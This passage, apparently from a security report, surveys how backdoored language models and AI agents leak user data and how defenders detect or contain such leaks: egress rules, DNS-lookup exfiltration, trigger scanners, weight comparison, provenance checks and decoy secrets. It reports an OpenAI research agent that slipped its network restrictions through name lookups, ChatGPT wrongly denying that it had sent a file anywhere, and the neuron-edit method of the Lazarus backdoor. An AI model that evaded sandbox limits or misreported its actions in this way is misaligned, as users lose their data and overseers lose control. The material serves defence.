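| Relevant information only | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| The same, with an open request for personal details | 40.3% | 27.1% |
| The same, with the request reworded as a factual remark | 86.7% | 81.2% |

The filters often caught a direct request for the user's location but usually missed a remark that costs vary by location. Even perfect filtering would have come too late to protect the stored profile, because the agent had already sent it in the request that produced these search results. DLP would have to inspect the outgoing request, which Zhang and Pei did not test.

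### Which tool calls egress rules would stop

Back-Reveal and the theft over several sessions both send data to a server that the attacker controls. A firewall that let the agent contact only approved servers would block both transfers, however well the attacker had disguised the data. DLP could block them only if it recognised the data in the request.

Zhang and Pei accept that strict egress rules reduce the risk, but consider a fixed list of allowed sites impractical for a general-purpose agent that has to search many sources. A research assistant that reads whatever pages a search returns would lose most of its value with such a list. The objection applies less to the insurer's claims agent, which may need only a handful of sites.

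A list of approved servers doesn't help if the attacker can receive data through one of them. The malware that JFrog found on Hugging Face uploaded stolen data to a page on that site, and a company that uses open models has probably approved the site. The time bomb poses the same problem, because the mail server is legitimate and only the recipient is wrong.

Companies can also overlook name lookups. Before a program connects to a website, it usually requests the site's numerical address from a name server, or resolver. The resolver may forward the request to a server run by the owner of that name, so the request can carry data to an attacker even if the firewall blocks every direct connection to the attacker's server.

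*Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, October 2026) reports a test at the security company JFrog in which a backdoored agent leaked a secret through a firewall that allowed only name lookups. With a resolver that accepted only approved names, the agent still tried to send the secret, but the attacker did not receive it.

Neither kind of egress rule stops the five attacks that leak data through the model's replies. Those attacks don't need the model's server to open a new connection, so a company could block all of the server's outgoing connections and still leak data to anyone who visited the chat page.

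### What has happened outside the laboratory

The evidence for the six cases comes from controlled experiments. The leaks Küchler and colleagues found in published models seem to have been accidental.

Several events outside these experiments involved part of such an attack. In one, Check Point Research tested the live ChatGPT service. ChatGPT's code environment could not open ordinary internet connections, but it could look up domain names, and the data left through those lookups. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it had sent the uploaded file anywhere, it answered that it had not. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself and finished fixing it on 20 February 2026.

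That leak required no change to the model's weights. A user could set it off by pasting in a malicious prompt, perhaps one advertised as a way to unlock paid features, or by opening a custom assistant with hidden instructions. Check Point Research demonstrated the leak with its own test data and reports no theft from real users.

Haryati and Zychlinski describe two similar events. In one, researchers at the security group Unit 42 used name lookups to get data out of an Amazon service for running AI-written code, which Amazon had advertised as having no external network access. The other involved no attacker. An OpenAI research agent still in training found that it could get past its network restrictions through name lookups, and used them to consult an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped letting its most capable models use tools until it had dealt with the problem.

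The malicious models on Hugging Face are the clearest evidence that criminals already use model repositories to steal data. But those attacks used conventional malware rather than a model that behaved normally for months and then responded to a trigger.

According to Haryati and Zychlinski, security researchers at the company ProjectDiscovery fine-tuned an open Qwen model for less than $50 and connected it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When a trigger phrase appeared, the model made the agent download a program that sent the project's stored passwords and keys to an outside server. This was also a demonstration, so it shows that the attack is cheap and works with real software, but not that anyone has used it against a victim.

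None of these reports describes a criminal using a backdoored model to collect real users' private data and release it on a trigger. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a victim might never connect the theft to the model. If someone used a stolen policy number for fraud, the insurer would probably look first for a stolen password or a dishonest employee. Its firewall log from months earlier would show only that a stranger had visited the chat page.

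## Controls that can find a backdoor or limit what it leaks

The insurer could have inspected the model before putting it online. It could also have set up its systems so that a backdoored model had less data to leak.

### Microsoft's scanner for poisoned models

Microsoft's post on detecting backdoors describes a scanner that needs the model's files but doesn't require the user to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) explains the scanner in full.

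The scanner first tries to make the model output its poisoned training examples. Language models memorise some of their training text, and poisoned models memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and records what the model writes next. It does this with 510 settings for choosing tokens, then collects recurring pieces of text as candidate triggers.

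It then puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions and measures three effects:

- **Attention.** A transformer decides how much each token should draw on the tokens before it. When a trigger is present, the tokens of the question draw on it very little, and the trigger's tokens draw mainly on one another.
- **Randomness.** A question usually has many possible answers, but a triggered model often heads straight for one.
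- **Change.** The answer the model would normally give becomes much less likely.

The usual measure of randomness is entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of each possible next token. If four tokens are equally likely, H is 2 bits. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, H falls to about 0.24 bits.

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the strongest combined effect and compares the model's answers with and without each one. If any candidate changes the answers enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

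Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It caught 36 of the 41 models that repeated a fixed hostile sentence when triggered, and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on the clean models, but with only 13 of them, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%. In the models it missed, the trigger was either absent from the recurring pieces of text or ranked below the top ten.

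The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger can also activate a backdoor. An attacker could use extra training to make the backdoor less responsive to inexact triggers.

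None of the 47 models leaked user data. The final comparison can detect only behaviour that someone has written a score for, so a defender looking for leaks would have to add scores for behaviour such as reciting system prompts or making unexpected tool calls. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, but a trigger that leaks data rarely does.

Triggers without fixed wording are another problem for the scanner. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test used one sampling setting instead of the scanner's 510, so the full scanner might have done better. A backdoor triggered by input length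 has no wording to recover, so testers have to look for it by varying the length.

Qin, Hua and colleagues started with a known hidden behaviour and tried to recover its semantic trigger, such as the year being 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains a poisoned model further until it can output its own trigger.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

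Microsoft's scanner has to run the suspect model. Khilar found triggers without running the model, by comparing its weights with those of trusted models. This method requires the suspect's base model and about five clean models fine-tuned from the same base.

Let ΔW be the difference between one table of weights in the suspect and the same table in a trusted model, and let xₖ be the numbers that represent token k when it reaches that table. The size of their product,

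σ(k) = ‖ΔW·xₖ‖

shows how strongly the difference affects that token. On its own this is nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of a given base model affects some tokens more than others. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its average μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) among the clean models:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Suppose one token scores 9, against a clean average of 8.5 and a standard deviation of 1, so its z-score is only 0.5. Another token scores 3, but its clean average is 1 and its standard deviation is 0.2, so it is the suspicious one, with a z-score of 10.

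On two small models, this method ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in the whole vocabulary for each of the 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar settled on the formula before choosing the triggers.

An attacker who knows the formula can defeat the method. When Khilar added a penalty for high scores to the poisoned training, the method failed to identify either of the two triggers tested, and both backdoors still worked every time. The main results also come from models with fewer than half a billion weights. Khilar cites a similar detector whose score (where 0.5 is no better than guessing) fell from a perfect 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

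The method suits a company that downloads a stranger's fine-tuned version of a well-known model, which is how Back-Reveal would reach its victims. It would probably not help against the query-stealing attack, because the publisher poisons the base model itself and there may be no clean copy to compare it with.

### Lazarus and the search for edited neurons

Khilar's backdoors came from poisoned training data, but *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, Lazarus, that doesn't need any. The attacker rewrites a few neurons that do almost nothing in normal use so that they produce a short command when the trigger appears. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, discovered the weakness on its own in February 2026.

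In one agent model, changing seven of more than 12,000 neurons in the last layer was enough to plant a backdoor. The model predicted the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of recorded sessions with the trigger and in none without it. An edited version of a larger model completed 37 of 88 ordinary terminal tasks, while the original completed 41. The model's owner could easily miss that difference. Microsoft's scanner might also miss such an edit, because the model would contain no traces of poisoned training.

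AI agents can also help find these edits. Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 up to two hours to inspect each model, without a clean copy or a description of the attack.

| Auditor | Models inspected | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
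| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

Astra's alarms were reliable, but it never declared a model clean. Opus did clear some models, but it wrongly cleared 47 of the edited ones.

The researchers also built a simple automatic detector from five measurements of the neurons in the last layer, two of them suggested by an AI's analysis. One measurement is whether a neuron has unusually large output weights, and another is whether those weights favour a particular token. The detector caught 32 of 35 edited models (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). It doesn't need a clean copy of the suspect model, but the researchers had to train it on 151 other models known to be edited or clean.

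A false-alarm rate of 9.7% is a serious problem for a large repository. If 100 of its 100,000 models had such an edit, the detector would flag about 91 of them along with nearly 9,700 clean models. The detector would be more useful to a company checking the three or four models it is considering.

All the edited models were variants of three base models with the same kind of edit, so the detector may miss other models or other kinds of edit. Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing a model directly with a trusted original where one exists. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights, whereas Lazarus changes a few by a large amount. The data traps of Feng and Tramèr also rely on a few very large weights, so the same comparison might expose them, though this study did not test that.

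### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

These tools look for traces that particular attacks leave. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors leave no trace that any practical test could find, if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe.

In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves the loan.

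Let h be an honestly trained classifier and h̃ the backdoored one, with +1 for approval and −1 for refusal. The key lets the firm turn any input x into a nearby input x′ for which

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test T that runs in a practical amount of time,

|Pr[T(h̃) = 1] − Pr[T(h) = 1]|

is negligible. In other words, no such test can tell the two classifiers apart noticeably better than by guessing.

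Goldwasser and colleagues proved this in two settings. In the first, the bank can only submit applications and read the answers. The firm can then use a digital signature, the technique that software companies use to prove who issued a file, to backdoor any classifier. The classifier changes its answer only when the application contains a valid signature, so finding such an application by testing would be as hard as forging a signature. This result doesn't cover a bank that inspects the model for the part that checks signatures.

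In the second setting, the bank sees all the weights and the training data. The proof covers two simple kinds of model that begin with a large set of random numbers. The firm uses the agreed training method and data but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern. To detect the pattern, the bank would have to solve a problem that cryptographers consider infeasible.

The proofs concern classifiers that give a wrong answer, and don't show that a data leak can be hidden in a language model this way. The scanner results also show that some backdoors can be detected. According to Khilar, later papers extended the second result to larger image models. Khilar also cites an argument that backdoors planted through poisoned data are easier to find because their triggers must be learnable.

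Some defences work without detecting the backdoor. The bank could supply the random numbers and require a mathematical proof that the firm followed the agreed procedure. The firm would need much more computing power, and the method doesn't work if the bank is also paying for the firm's expertise in designing the training. The bank could instead add random noise to each application to disrupt the firm's small changes, but it would have to know roughly how large those changes are. Further training is less promising because the signature backdoor can survive it.

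### What provenance records can prove

If a scan can miss a backdoor, it matters more who made the model and who has handled it since. In March 2026, cybersecurity agencies from eight countries, including Australia, the United States and Japan, jointly issued NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, which gives guidance on this.

The guidance recommends that organisations ask for an AI bill of materials, which lists what went into a model, including the sources of its training data. It also recommends checking each file's hash or digital signature and keeping a register of tested and approved versions. If the insurer recorded the hash of its approved weights, it could detect whether an insider had later swapped them for a poisoned set.

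Hashes and signatures only show that a file hasn't changed since someone published or signed it. A malicious publisher can sign a backdoored model, and the signature will be valid. Provenance checks therefore do little against the query-stealing attack or Back-Reveal if the attacker is the original publisher. They help more against altered copies and hijacked accounts.

Conversion is harder to handle, because a converted model is a new file whose hash doesn't match the original's. The insurer could do the conversion itself or require a signed record of who did it. Zeng and colleagues describe signed manifests that list a model's earlier versions and later changes.

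Some of the guidance is weaker against the attacks in the six cases. NCSC New Zealand recommends "immutable graph formats" as a protection against hidden code, but Küchler's backdoor is part of the graph, so a format that preserves the graph would preserve the backdoor. Regular performance tests won't reveal a backdoor if they never include the trigger. The guidance also suggests pruning or fine-tuning a model to disrupt tampering, but that may weaken a backdoor without removing it, as fine-tuning did to Wen's system-prompt leak.

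### Controls that limit the damage

A company can also assume its model might be backdoored and limit what the model could leak. The table lists six controls that do this and shows which attacks each would probably stop. These judgements are based on how the attacks work, because the experiments tested few of the controls directly. For decoy secrets, "yes" means the company has a good chance of learning about the leak afterwards.

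| Attack | Remove private data before training | Refuse outside code | Separate private data from network access | Approved destinations only | Decoy secrets | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | Partly | Yes | No | No | Unlikely | No |
| Data traps | Partly | No | No | No | Unlikely | No |
| Query stealing | Partly | No | No | No | Unlikely | No |
| Model code | Mostly | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
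| Computation graph | No | No | No | No | Unlikely | No |
| System-prompt leak | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Time bomb | No | No | Yes | If it covers email recipients | Only in tests | Yes |
| Back-Reveal | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Theft over several sessions | No | No | If memory counts as private data | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of the six is much use against the computation-graph attack, which calls for a proof that the graph keeps users apart.

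**Removing private data.** The insurer could replace names and policy numbers in its letters with placeholders before fine-tuning, and the model would still learn the firm's style. Automatic rules can make many of these replacements. If the rules were as accurate at finding secrets as the malicious code in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, the insurer would miss about ten secrets in 850, and about one in eight of the passages it replaced would contain nothing sensitive.

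Other private data is harder to remove. A letter about a rare illness may identify its writer even after the name is removed, and a face classifier can't learn from photographs without faces. The joint guidance suggests training on synthetic data based on the real records, but recommends real data where possible because synthetic data can introduce bias.

**Refusing outside code** would stop the attacks through training code and model code, but reviewing the code first may not. Li and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro audit their malicious project 20 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 10 times. Neither identified the theft in any audit, and both described the code as unusual engineering or data maintenance. A company that refuses all such code can't use many popular models until a trusted library supports them. For companies that accept the risk, Li and colleagues suggest restricting the custom training operations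 that model code can define.

**Separating private data from network access** is a form of least privilege, the principle that software should have only the permissions its task requires. A Lazarus backdoor may produce only one short command, but that command can download a larger program that runs with all the agent's permissions. Zeng and colleagues therefore advise giving an agent access to credentials and sensitive files only when it needs them.

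This restriction would make the agent less convenient to use. The insurer's claims agent could no longer read a customer's file and look up a hospital's address in the same session, so an employee would have to copy the address from one session to the other. The agent would also need separate memories for the two kinds of session.

The same principle applies to a model fine-tuned on private records. If the insurer had let only its claims staff use the model, the stranger could not have queried it. The public chat page could have used a model not trained on the letters, though its answers might have been less in the firm's style.

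US and Australian agencies published joint guidance on AI agents on 1 May 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, the guidance recommends building in security controls from the outset and starting with lower-risk tasks.

**Approved destinations.** Someone has to maintain the list, and an agent that searches widely would be hard to restrict to it. For email, the insurer needs a rule about recipients as well as servers. If its assistant could email only the address in the customer's record, the time bomb's email to the attacker would fail. Customers who wanted a form sent elsewhere would have to ask staff.

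### Decoy secrets

A decoy secret is a fake credential or record that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. The insurer could put a fake API key in its training data and configure the service it appears to open so that any attempt to use the key raises an alarm.

In the experiments on model code, Li and colleagues recovered fake secrets, which the malicious code could not distinguish from real ones. This shows that a model can memorise and release decoys.

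The chance of an alarm depends on how many decoys there are and how many stolen keys the attacker tries. Suppose the training data contains 850 real keys and 10 decoys, and the attacker tries 20 keys at random. The chance that at least one is a decoy is

1 − (850/860)²⁰ ≈ 0.21

or 21%. With 100 decoys it rises to about 89%. Adding that many would take some work, because the decoys have to look like real keys, and the model would spend some of its capacity memorising them.

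Decoys still work when the attacker disguises the stolen text to get past DLP, because the attacker has to decode a key before trying it. They can also be placed outside the training data. A fake key in the system prompt could expose a system-prompt leak, and an invented customer file could expose the theft that happens over several sessions. For Back-Reveal, the insurer could create a test user whose email address appears nowhere else and watch for messages sent to it.

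Decoys raise an alarm only after data has leaked, and the alarm may not show how it leaked. They also work only if the attacker uses the stolen data in a way that triggers the alarm, and someone who reads about a customer's hospital stay doesn't have to log in anywhere. The query-stealing attack recovered no random keys in Li's tests, so a decoy key would probably not reveal it.

### Human approval before data leaves

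Zeng and colleagues recommend that a human reviewer approve an agent's commands, file changes and outgoing data before they take effect. Approval could stop the time bomb and both attacks on an agent's memory, but only if the reviewer sees each request in full, including the whole web address. Approving a tool once for all later requests would not be enough.

Approval also takes time. If the insurer's agent made 200 outgoing requests a day and a careful check took 15 seconds, the checks would take 50 minutes a day, and staff would probably start approving requests without reading them. The insurer could reduce the work by requiring approval only for requests that go to a new recipient or contain customer data, but software would then have to recognise that data, and Back-Reveal encodes the profile before sending it. Reviewers should therefore also see any request that contains text they can't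 read, and refuse it unless someone can explain the text.
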